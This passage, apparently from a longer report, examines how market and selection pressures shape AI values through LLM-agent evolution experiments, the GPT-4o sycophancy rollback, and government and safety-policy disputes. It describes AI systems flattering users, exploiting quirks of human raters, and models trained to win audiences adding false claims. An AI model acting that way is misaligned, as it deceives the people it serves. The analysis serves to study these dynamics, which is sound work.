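Strategy-stealing relies on an agent's values no longer affecting how well it competes. A sufficiently far-sighted agent would do whatever was most competitive for now and pursue its real aims later.

But "later" may be many generations of AI away, and the agent has to make sure its successors still have the same aims. Suppose two lines of AI systems could each double their resources with every generation. One uses a tenth of its resources to check its successors' values, so it grows by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. The line that doesn't check would be 2.9 times as large after 10 generations and 194 times as large after 50. If checking took only a thousandth of its resources, the careful line would be about 5% smaller after 50 generations.

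The careless line's original values wouldn't really have won, because they would probably have changed along the way. Its many descendants would have different goals, and those that aimed to expand would tend to become more common. But a completely careless agent would also be at a disadvantage, because successors nothing like it wouldn't inherit whatever made it successful. Competition may therefore favour values that are fairly stable but not completely fixed. An AI permanently devoted to human welfare would then be at the same disadvantage as one permanently devoted to paperclips.

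There are reasons to think checking could become easy. Assadi points out that AI systems needn't age or die, that they could use error correction to preserve complicated values, and that someone could reset them to an earlier version if their goals drifted. These methods work best for keeping an existing system as it is. A new, more capable design is harder to check, because there may be no earlier version to compare it with in situations its predecessors couldn't handle. A company that waits until it understands the new design may lose to one that doesn't wait.

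If technology eventually stopped improving, the careful agents could copy themselves instead of designing successors. But Assadi notes that a long standstill would also allow more time for selection to favour whatever works best with the existing technology. At present, technology changes so quickly that a practice may become obsolete before its competitive advantage can make it widespread.

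## Selection experiments with populations of language models

Researchers can copy and discard prompts thousands of times to see which ones spread, though they can't watch 50 generations of AI companies compete. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an early experiment like this in 2024. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes how twelve agents running on the same model decided how much to give each other over twelve rounds, each following a one-sentence strategy it had written. The higher-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice and scores.

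Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and agents running on GPT-4o became less cooperative, while runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. When agents could spend resources to punish each other, the Claude agents did so sparingly and earned somewhat more. The Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources.

These models are long out of date, and different runs of the same model ended differently. Pilgrim and colleagues add that the design can't separate the effect of selection from the effect of how new agents write their strategies. Claude agents may have become more generous because generous agents survived, or because Claude tends to write generous strategies whatever advice it reads.

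### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. Each population had 20 agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, they lost 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine for mistakes, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a small piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation" to make a replacement.

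The agents couldn't plan for any of this because nobody told them the payment rule or how they were doing, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No market | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

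An agent that is right 37% of the time loses 215 units a round in the first market, and it needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the second market, an agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units a round even if all its answers are right, so it goes bankrupt after five rounds. Prompts with lines such as "You are a silent calculator" took over. In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

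Accuracy fell in the second market, even though nobody charged for it, because Claude needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between token use and accuracy was 0.82. Biologists call characteristics linked in this way correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other.

The researchers chose the task because of this link, but buyers often won't know what else comes with the trait they are paying for. For example, an assistant that warns customers about a product's faults probably writes longer answers than one that doesn't. A shop that keeps whichever assistant is cheapest to run could end up with the less candid one without having preferred it.

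The row without a market is a neutral control. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Any steady trend must come from the rewriting, which is the mutation term in the Price equation. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs this could be chance, but Claude may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Some of the rise to 94% may therefore not be due to the fines. The fall to 10% is better evidence of selection, because accuracy moved in the opposite direction from the control.

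Accuracy is a trait, not a value. An agent told not to show its working may be trying just as hard to get the right answer as one that does show it, and with a calculator it might get there in very few tokens. An experiment about values has to vary what the agents are trying to achieve.

### Collective and selfish assistants

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to doing this. The researchers prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to devise strategies for three games. They requested a "Collective" attitude in some prompts, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and a "Selfish" one in others, using words such as "opportunistic". The model that devised each strategy then turned it into a short program. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and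 game, so they could simulate large populations without running the models again.

The population consisted of 512 simulated users, each with a model and an attitude. In each generation, they played a game in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then looked at one other user and might copy that user's model and attitude. The pressure to copy success was mild. A user copied a peer with an equal payoff 50% of the time, and a user with the lowest possible payoff copied one with the highest only 73% of the time. Users also occasionally switched model or attitude at random. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size.

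The public goods game was like the coin game without fines, and its pot doubled. In the common resource game, players harvested a shared stock, such as a forest, which could disappear if they took too much. In the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest possible (100%).

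| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |

If payoffs had not mattered, random switching would have kept the Collective share at about 50%. A share of 40% therefore means the Collective attitude was at a disadvantage even in small groups, and 56% means it was barely ahead. In the common resource game with groups of four, users selected a model much more than an attitude. By the end, 84% of them used Gemini, split almost evenly between the two attitudes. Gemini's programs conserved the resource in small groups whichever attitude the prompt asked for.

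Group size matters partly because it changes what a contributor gets back. A player who puts one coin into a pot that doubles gets back half a coin in a group of four, but only about 0.03 coins in a group of 64. Large random groups also differ less from one another. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely Collective, but almost no groups of 64 will be. Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection probably sustained the Collective attitude in small groups, because groups made up only of Collective users did so well.

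That can't be the whole explanation for the public goods game. When groups form at random, F_ST is about one divided by the group size, or 0.25 for groups of four. If players either always contributed or never did, contributing to a pot that doubles would spread only if F_ST were above 0.5. The results also hardly changed when users played 16 games per generation instead of four, even though playing more games evens out the luck of landing in a good group.

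The programs' reactions to each other probably matter too. Many Collective programs contribute only if enough other players did so in the previous round. In a group of four, one cheat can stop the others from contributing, and then the cheat loses too. In a group of 64, the others may not react to one cheat, so cheating goes unpunished until many players do it.

Small groups helped much less in the collective risk game. Once half the group contributes, any further contribution is wasted, and Collective programs often contributed when they didn't need to. A Selfish player in such a group could keep its money without doing any harm.

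The attitudes were also less distinct than their names suggest. In the common resource game, all three models responded to prompts containing the word "collective" with strategies closer to the Selfish ones than to those from the other Collective prompts. The players were anonymous and couldn't talk, so nobody could build a reputation or avoid a known cheat. The result for groups of 64 is therefore most relevant where many assistants share a resource without knowing each other, such as an overloaded website, and less relevant to markets where customers know which company they are dealing with.

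### Voting on rules and copying winners

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents could make rules to protect a shared lake, as people who share a fishing ground often do. Some agents started with an altruistic norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one. They had no table of payoffs. In each round, agents chose how hard to fish, ate a fixed amount, and could give up some of their own payoff to punish someone. They saw how some of the others had done, then proposed rules in plain language and voted for one. A run ended when the fish ran out, when any agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

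When fish bred slowly, societies of larger models lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while societies of smaller models collapsed early whether or not they started out altruistic. When fish bred quickly, altruistic societies of smaller models sometimes caught too little and starved. Agents can hold a norm that most people would approve of and still apply it so badly that their group dies out.

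The researchers also tested three of the models with voting, information about other agents' results, or both removed. Societies with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Those that could only learn from each other's results lasted 17.6, and those that could only vote lasted 27.1. Voting societies that began with selfish norms lasted longest, at 38.2 rounds. Copying others may have helped so little because the agent with the most fish in the short term is often the one depleting the lake.

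Voting didn't help every model. GPT-4o societies that could only vote lasted 16.7 rounds. Each combination of conditions had only ten runs. All the versions allowed punishment, so the comparison doesn't measure its effect. In a separate simulation with simple rule-following agents, cooperation declined quickly once the researchers switched punishment off.

### Conventions and committed minorities

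Agents can also come to share a practice without any of them being copied or removed. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a 2025 experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which 24 agents met in random pairs and each picked one of ten names. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if they picked the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and didn't know that it belonged to a population. Each population still settled on a shared name. The name varied between runs, but populations settled on some names more often than others, even though individual agents had shown no such preference.

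In a follow-up, Flint and colleagues gave agents a choice of two words and found that larger populations were more predictable. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. For large populations, the researchers used simple simulated agents that chose words with probabilities measured from the real models. A small population's convention can depend on its history, while slight biases from the model's training may determine a large population's convention every time.

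Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority of agents can overturn an established convention. To see how this could happen, suppose everyone in a large population uses one word, and each agent switches to a new word if at least three of its last five partners used it. If 10% of agents always use the new word, fewer than 1% of the others will see it that often, and the old convention survives. If 25% always use it, about 10% of the others will switch. That makes the new word more common, so more agents switch, until nearly everyone uses it.

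A company that ran a quarter of the agents in such a market could therefore change the convention for everyone, even if the new one was no better. But its agents would have to accept losses at first, because most of their partners would still use the old word.

### Groups that compete

*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when their groups also competed with each other. Most of the increase was in cooperation within groups, as one would expect from research on humans.

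Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, let the constitutions of two rival factions evolve. Three agents started with instructions to cooperate, and three with instructions to free-ride. Over 30 generations, an automated search rewrote the two constitutions in turn to find versions that scored well against the current opponent. The cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78, and the free-riders' from 0.18 to 0.78.

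The score rewarded each faction for using the common pot and penalized free-riding within the faction, so the "free-riders" had good reason to stop. The result therefore doesn't show that free-riding does as well as cooperation. When Kumar and colleagues instead rewarded the free-riders only for lowering the cooperators' score, the cooperators averaged just 0.20. The main result comes from a single run, though three more runs with different multipliers ended similarly.

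In these games, cooperation benefited other players. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) tested a norm that benefits only outsiders, in this case humans. Language-model agents ran 100 farms, half growing hops and half barley. To make beer, a farm had to trade with one that grew the other crop, and either farm could refuse after reading the other's constitution. Each farm then gave some of its beer to humans and invested the rest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms died and new ones replaced them. The more a farm had invested, the more likely a new farm was to inherit its constitution.

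Constitutions also changed during a farm's life. Agents revised them after every round to record what they had learned, such as which seeds grew best. Each agent also had a 25% chance each round of having to rewrite one of its principles from scratch.

Chassang compared four starting constitutions:

- Altruists gave humans at least half their beer and traded with anyone.
- Enforcers also refused to trade with farms that didn't promise humans at least 40%.
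- Norm enforcers also refused to trade with farms that weren't selective about their own partners, which is a metanorm.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers gave half if their partner promised to share and 30% otherwise. They relaxed their trading rules when average sharing fell below 40%.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
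| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

These figures cover all 100 rounds, but sharing declined over time under every constitution. By the last 20 rounds, farms descended from the first three types gave humans only about 6% of their beer. Norm enforcers gave away a larger share than enforcers did, but they refused so many trades that humans received hardly any more beer.

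A simplified version of Chassang's model explains why enforcement failed. Suppose enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, while selfish farms keep everything. If a share *u* of farms is selfish, an enforcer finds a willing partner with probability 1 − *u* and invests half its beer. A selfish farm finds one with probability *u* and invests all of it. Enforcers grow faster only if (1 − *u*)/2 is greater than *u*, so fewer than a third of farms can be selfish. It therefore takes fewer accidental changes to turn a population of enforcers selfish than to turn it back, as in the stag hunt.

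Pragmatic enforcers do better because they weaken themselves less when they are outnumbered. In Chassang's theoretical version, they give humans nothing until enforcers are a large enough majority. Whether people would endorse that constitution depends partly on how long they would have to wait to receive anything.

Competition between groups wouldn't preserve this norm, because beer given to humans doesn't help any farm expand. A region of generous farms would grow more slowly than a region of selfish ones. In the condition *b* × F_ST > *c*, *b* is zero. This kind of generosity can survive only if it brings some return, such as access to trading partners.

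None of these four versions of the experiment is a neutral control like Pilgrim's. Agents revised their constitutions to become more productive, which may have weakened promises to humans even without selection. The speed of the decline is also weak evidence about real markets, because Chassang chose high rates of replacement and rewriting to make the simulations cheaper.

### Selection among people who use AI

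Competition may also change how people use AI. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who learn a skill by copying the best person they know. The simulation used no language models. Light users ask an AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while heavy users let the AI do most of it. In the model, both kinds of use improve the average result and make the results more alike, and heavy use has the larger effect on both.

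Suppose a typical person without AI falls 10 points short of the expert they copy, and the results have a spread of 3 on the model's scale. In one version of the model, light AI use cuts the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, while heavy use cuts both by half. By the model's formula, heavy users would average 4.1 points below the expert, and light users 6.4 points below. But the best of 100 heavy users would beat the expert by about 2.8 points, compared with about 6.8 for the best of 100 light users. The next generation copies the best person, so a group of light users eventually overtakes a group of heavy users. In the researchers' simulation, this took 18 generations.

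Heavy use still won when everyone could learn from everyone else, because each heavy user did better than the light users around them. Across repeated runs, light use could take over only when people learned how to use AI from their own group more than about 90% of the time. When people learned from other groups more often, heavy use spread into the groups of light users before those groups' advantage could build up.

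This is a clear example of how competition could select a habit that leaves everyone worse off. However, the result assumes that AI makes people's work more alike, and it depends on how much. Zhong and colleagues cite some evidence for this assumption, but they chose the numbers themselves. Better AI might also start producing the unusual ideas that people had stopped producing.

### Trained values and open competition

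Most of these experiments vary prompts or strategies, though much of what specifies a model's values is its training. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that real-world selection acts on whole trained models and the lines of models that descend from them. In Pilgrim's market, Claude's training stayed the same, so selection could only favour prompts that brought out different behaviour from the same model. Willis and colleagues let users choose between three models, but none had a successor.

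Selection pressure may also affect prompts and trained values differently. If Claude refuses to deceive customers whatever its prompt says, a market that rewards deception can't select for a prompt that makes it deceive them. The market could still lead users to switch to another company's model, or lead Anthropic to train the next Claude differently. To test this, researchers would have to retrain models over several generations and compare them with models retrained without selection. Experiments that train models to win over audiences cover one step of this process.

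The researchers usually set the agents' goals too. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents to finish with as many units as possible, and Ashery and colleagues told theirs to maximise their points. *In Search of Machine Normativity* points out that the results then follow largely from the payoffs. Such results reveal little about what the models would pursue if nobody gave them a score. A model may also recognise a public goods game from its training data and play as the textbooks describe.

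All these experiments are closer to the breeder setting than to an ecosystem, even when nobody picks the winners by hand, because the researchers decided what an agent could do, what it earned and how success led to copying. Pilgrim's agents couldn't advertise, form a cartel or persuade anyone to change the payment rule. Chassang's farms could discipline each other only because each needed a partner to make beer. In open competition, a farm could buy land for the other crop and grow both, so refusing to trade with it would no longer be a punishment.

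## What customers, developers and governments select for now

When Pilgrim and colleagues charged simulated agents for tokens, the agents made arithmetic errors, which nobody had intended. Buyers can also change AI values unintentionally. Their choices are harder to interpret than experimental results because markets have no neutral control and a product can succeed for many reasons besides its values.

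### Customers and flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. In training, a model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the model becomes more likely to write responses that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

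Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 10 points and a flattering one 7, while users' ratings give them 5 and 10. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and users' ratings for 20%, the candid answer scores higher, 9.0 to 7.6. If each counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 8.5 to 7.5.

Users then seemed to favour the update a second time, when OpenAI tried it on a small number of them before the full release. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

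After the release, the pressure turned against flattery. OpenAI began restoring the old version of GPT‑4o on 28 April, three days after the rollout ended. People who rate one answer at a time may reward flattery that they would object to if they saw the whole pattern. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI didn't publish how strongly users had preferred the update, which also changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. So the ratings may explain only part of the flattery. Still, the episode fits a mechanism that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes, in which an AI system exploits quirks in the people judging it instead of giving better answers. Harris's model predicts the same behavior when people reward systems for seeming useful.

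OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Protests from users, some of whom said they had lost a friend, led OpenAI to restore it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

So the campaign kept GPT-4o available to a small group of customers for about six more months. This doesn't prove that they wanted flattery, since OpenAI had already undone the worst of it. They may have missed the model's warmth or writing style. The 0.1% figure is also a poor measure of demand, because people had to pay for the old model and select it themselves, while the new one was the default.

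### Training models to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who said what they thought of each pair and chose a favourite.

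In one method, the researchers trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict what the audience had said. They trained on 1,024 products, candidates or stories and tested on a different 1,024. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or harmful content.

The table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

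| Task and model | Trained model's win rate | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

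GPT-4o still found no false claims in most messages. The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained by different methods, and the model with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points in sales.

It is also unclear whether the false claims persuaded anyone. Qwen's false sales claims increased by about 40%, yet its win rate barely changed. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Perhaps training a model on any selection of its own messages makes it slightly less accurate. A control like Pilgrim's, with the model trained on randomly chosen messages, could test this.

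The gain in persuasiveness seems real. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. If that advantage compounded over ten rounds of competition, the trained model's market share would rise from half to about 92%.

But these customers never received the watch case. In a real shop, some of them would notice that it wasn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review. The experiment leaves out the main way honesty benefits a seller, so its results apply more to one-off purchases and claims that nobody can check than to a shop that depends on regular customers.

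### Governments and limits on use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military forbade using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions did the company no obvious harm for about two years. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department also awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

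That autumn, the Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The limit on mass domestic surveillance is clearly a matter of principle, since he considered such surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where the law permits it. The limit on fully autonomous weapons is less clearly so, because he thought they might one day be vital for defence but that current AI was too unreliable to run them.

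On 27 February, the day after Amodei's refusal, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal included protections against the same two uses, but Amodei called those protections "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff that later leaked.

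The Pentagon could punish Anthropic more easily because it had alternatives. Hegseth had told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records showing close ties between the military and OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as Anthropic.

Anthropic feared that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with questions and doubts. By September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off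 Anthropic by October*, reported that it would soon move the rest.

Two courts have disagreed about what the government was punishing. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The judge noted that the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years and that nobody had called the company a supply chain risk until the argument became public. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, a senior Pentagon official sent Anthropic draft contract terms with the message "I think we are very close here."

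Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the court found the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

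The second designation therefore remains in force, while the first court's ruling has blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree.

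If the first court is right about the motive, the government was selecting for companies that keep quiet, and one that did so might have kept the same limits without such a severe penalty. If the appeals court is right, the government was selecting against the limits themselves. Either way, rivals can learn from Anthropic's punishment. The dissenting judge warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

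The pressure was on the developer's contract more than on the model's trained values. Anthropic couldn't technically enforce the two limits or see what the military did with Claude. But the appeals court also treated training as part of the risk, because Anthropic reshapes Claude's behaviour with each new version.

A customer can put more direct pressure on a model's refusals and get the developer to remove them without making any threats. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. That may well have been an improvement, since a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases.

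Refusing the Pentagon also brought Anthropic some benefits. The day after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, though the news coverage alone would have attracted some people. In April, senior White House officials still discussed Anthropic's new model, Mythos, with the company, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Apparently, customers who dislike a developer's values may return if its model is capable enough.

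### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies account for competition. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

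Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception in a footnote but did not include the promise to stay ahead of the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Suppose five developers all have safeguards rated 10 on some scale, and one lowers its safeguards to 4. If the other four may relax theirs as far as they like, the least careful company can set the standard for everyone. If they must stay at least one point above it, they can drop only to 5. That is still a large drop, and they could go lower if the first company relaxed its safeguards again.

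These clauses could also discourage a company from relaxing its safeguards first, because rivals would follow and take away its advantage. This works best if rivals can follow quickly, since a company that expects a six-month lead may think that worth the risk. Developers could also agree on common minimum safeguards, as far as antitrust law allows.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't make sufficiently capable models safe in time. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors raced ahead. This is a fairly clear case of competition weakening a safety commitment, though competition wasn't the only reason. Anthropic had also found it harder than expected to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold.

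### Are published values becoming more alike?

If every developer adopted the same values, customers could no longer favour one set over another. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution already overlap a good deal. Both tell models to be honest and not to flatter, and both rule out help with weapons that could kill huge numbers of people.

Some of this similarity comes from developers borrowing from each other. Anthropic's first published constitution, in 2023, included principles based on rules that DeepMind had written for a chatbot called Sparrow. But developers may also reach the same rules independently, because they face the same laws and complaints.

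The documents have become less alike in form. The 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, while the 2026 version explains its reasoning at length and relies heavily on the model's judgement. The Model Spec is organised around a chain of command, which determines whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. With so few documents, it is hard to identify a trend in either direction.

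Large customers could make developers more alike in practice, even if their published values differ. If the Pentagon puts "any lawful use" into every AI contract, all its suppliers will have to offer much the same terms. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so the company could change a specialised model for government without changing the published text.

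## Whether survival is evidence of goodness

Suppose that in fifty years nearly all AI systems share a set of values that has outlasted hundreds of rivals. Their survival wouldn't make those values good, but it could be evidence that they are. Similarly, a restaurant's forty years in business are some evidence that people like the food, because restaurants with bad food tend to lose customers and close. If bad values also tend to undermine themselves, the values that last will on average be better than those that vanish.

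### The case that it is

Philosophers say that one thing tracks another when it reliably varies with it, as a thermometer reading tracks the temperature. The argument that survival tracks goodness has four steps:

1. Norms that harm people provoke resistance, drive people away and take effort to enforce.
2. Resistance, departures and enforcement weaken the group.
3. Groups with less harmful norms replace the weakened groups, or the weakened groups copy them.
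4. Norms that have lasted a long time therefore tend to be better than norms that haven't.

A norm's survival is stronger evidence that it is good when harmful norms disappear much faster than good ones. Suppose half of all new norms are harmful, and that a harmful norm has a 50% chance of lasting through any given century while a good one has an 80% chance. Then 62% of the norms that last one century are good, rising to 91% of those that last five. But if harmful norms have a 78% chance of lasting each century, only 53% of the five-century survivors are good, so a norm's age is almost no evidence of its goodness.

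The philosopher Joshua Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, applied the argument to slavery. Blake (2012), reviewing Cohen's *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, explains Cohen's view that slavery was unjust because it went against the well-being, autonomy and dignity of enslaved people. The same facts made slavery hard to maintain, because enslaved people resisted, at great expense to their owners, and other people came to oppose slavery on moral grounds. So the injustice of slavery partly explains why it ended.

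Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives a more general version. Railton judges a society by what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. A society that neglects some group's interests falls short of this standard and risks unrest. When unrest comes, it pushes the society to take that group more seriously. Railton's examples include the revolts against feudal estates and the movements for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining.

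This can start without anyone believing that the society is unjust. People who think their society is perfectly fair may still work badly and stop respecting officials if it treats them badly, and they may come to see it as unfair only later. Many rebels rise up because somebody has taken away a customary right, not because they want anything new, but the society they end up with gives them more weight than the old one did.

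In *The Fatal Conceit*, the economist Friedrich Hayek observes that people dislike rules about property, contracts and trade, which often stop them from following their instincts. He argues that these rules spread because the groups that followed them had more children and took in more outsiders, even though hardly anyone understood why the rules worked. He concludes that anyone who wants to change an inherited rule should bear the burden of proof. He still allows criticism of old rules, partly because rulers have so often used force to influence which ones survived.

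This argument mostly supports the claim that old rules help a population grow, which isn't the same as making its members' lives good. Hayek also thought that a group whose members obeyed the command to treat everyone as a neighbour could never have grown into a large trading society. If he was right, competition has worked against one of the moral ideals that people admire most. The argument gives little support to AI values in particular, because a typical AI model is in use for a year or two, while rules about property have survived thousands of years of wars, famines and changes of government.

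Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) offers a version that depends less on groups failing. Animals migrate and copy each other, but only people do so because they have seen that others live more freely or are better off. So human interests are among the strongest selection pressures on norms. Sauer's example is the medieval German town of Magdeburg, whose law no longer held a man responsible for a murder his son committed. More than 80 other towns copied Magdeburg's laws and institutions over the following centuries. The rule was fairer, and it probably deterred crime better, since murderers could no longer shift part of the punishment onto their relatives.

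Punishment can stabilise any norm, but Kelly and Davis, whom Sauer quotes, think that norms that appeal to empathy and fairness spread more easily. They call this a "moral hidden hand".

Sauer's version applies to AI as long as people choose which systems to use. If customers can tell that an assistant cheats them and can switch to another, their interests will help determine which assistants survive. If AI systems choose which other systems to hire and copy, survival will depend on the preferences of the systems that choose.

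### Cheap repression and the long life of slavery

Harmful norms provoke resistance, but the people who benefit from them may be able to suppress it for less than they gain. Suppose a landowner hires 100 free workers, who each produce 12 coins a year and receive 8 in wages. The owner keeps 400 coins. If the owner enslaves them instead, each produces only 10 coins but costs just 3 to feed and 2 to guard, so the owner keeps 500.

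Slavery leaves this estate as a whole with 800 coins a year after paying for guards, instead of 1,200. But the owner has more to spend on land and soldiers than a neighbour who pays wages, and would gain by freeing the workers only if guards cost more than 3 coins per worker. Railton allows for this possibility. Societies that ignore a group's interests may waste its talents, but they may also get more labour out of it at less expense, and which effect is larger depends on what they produce and how.

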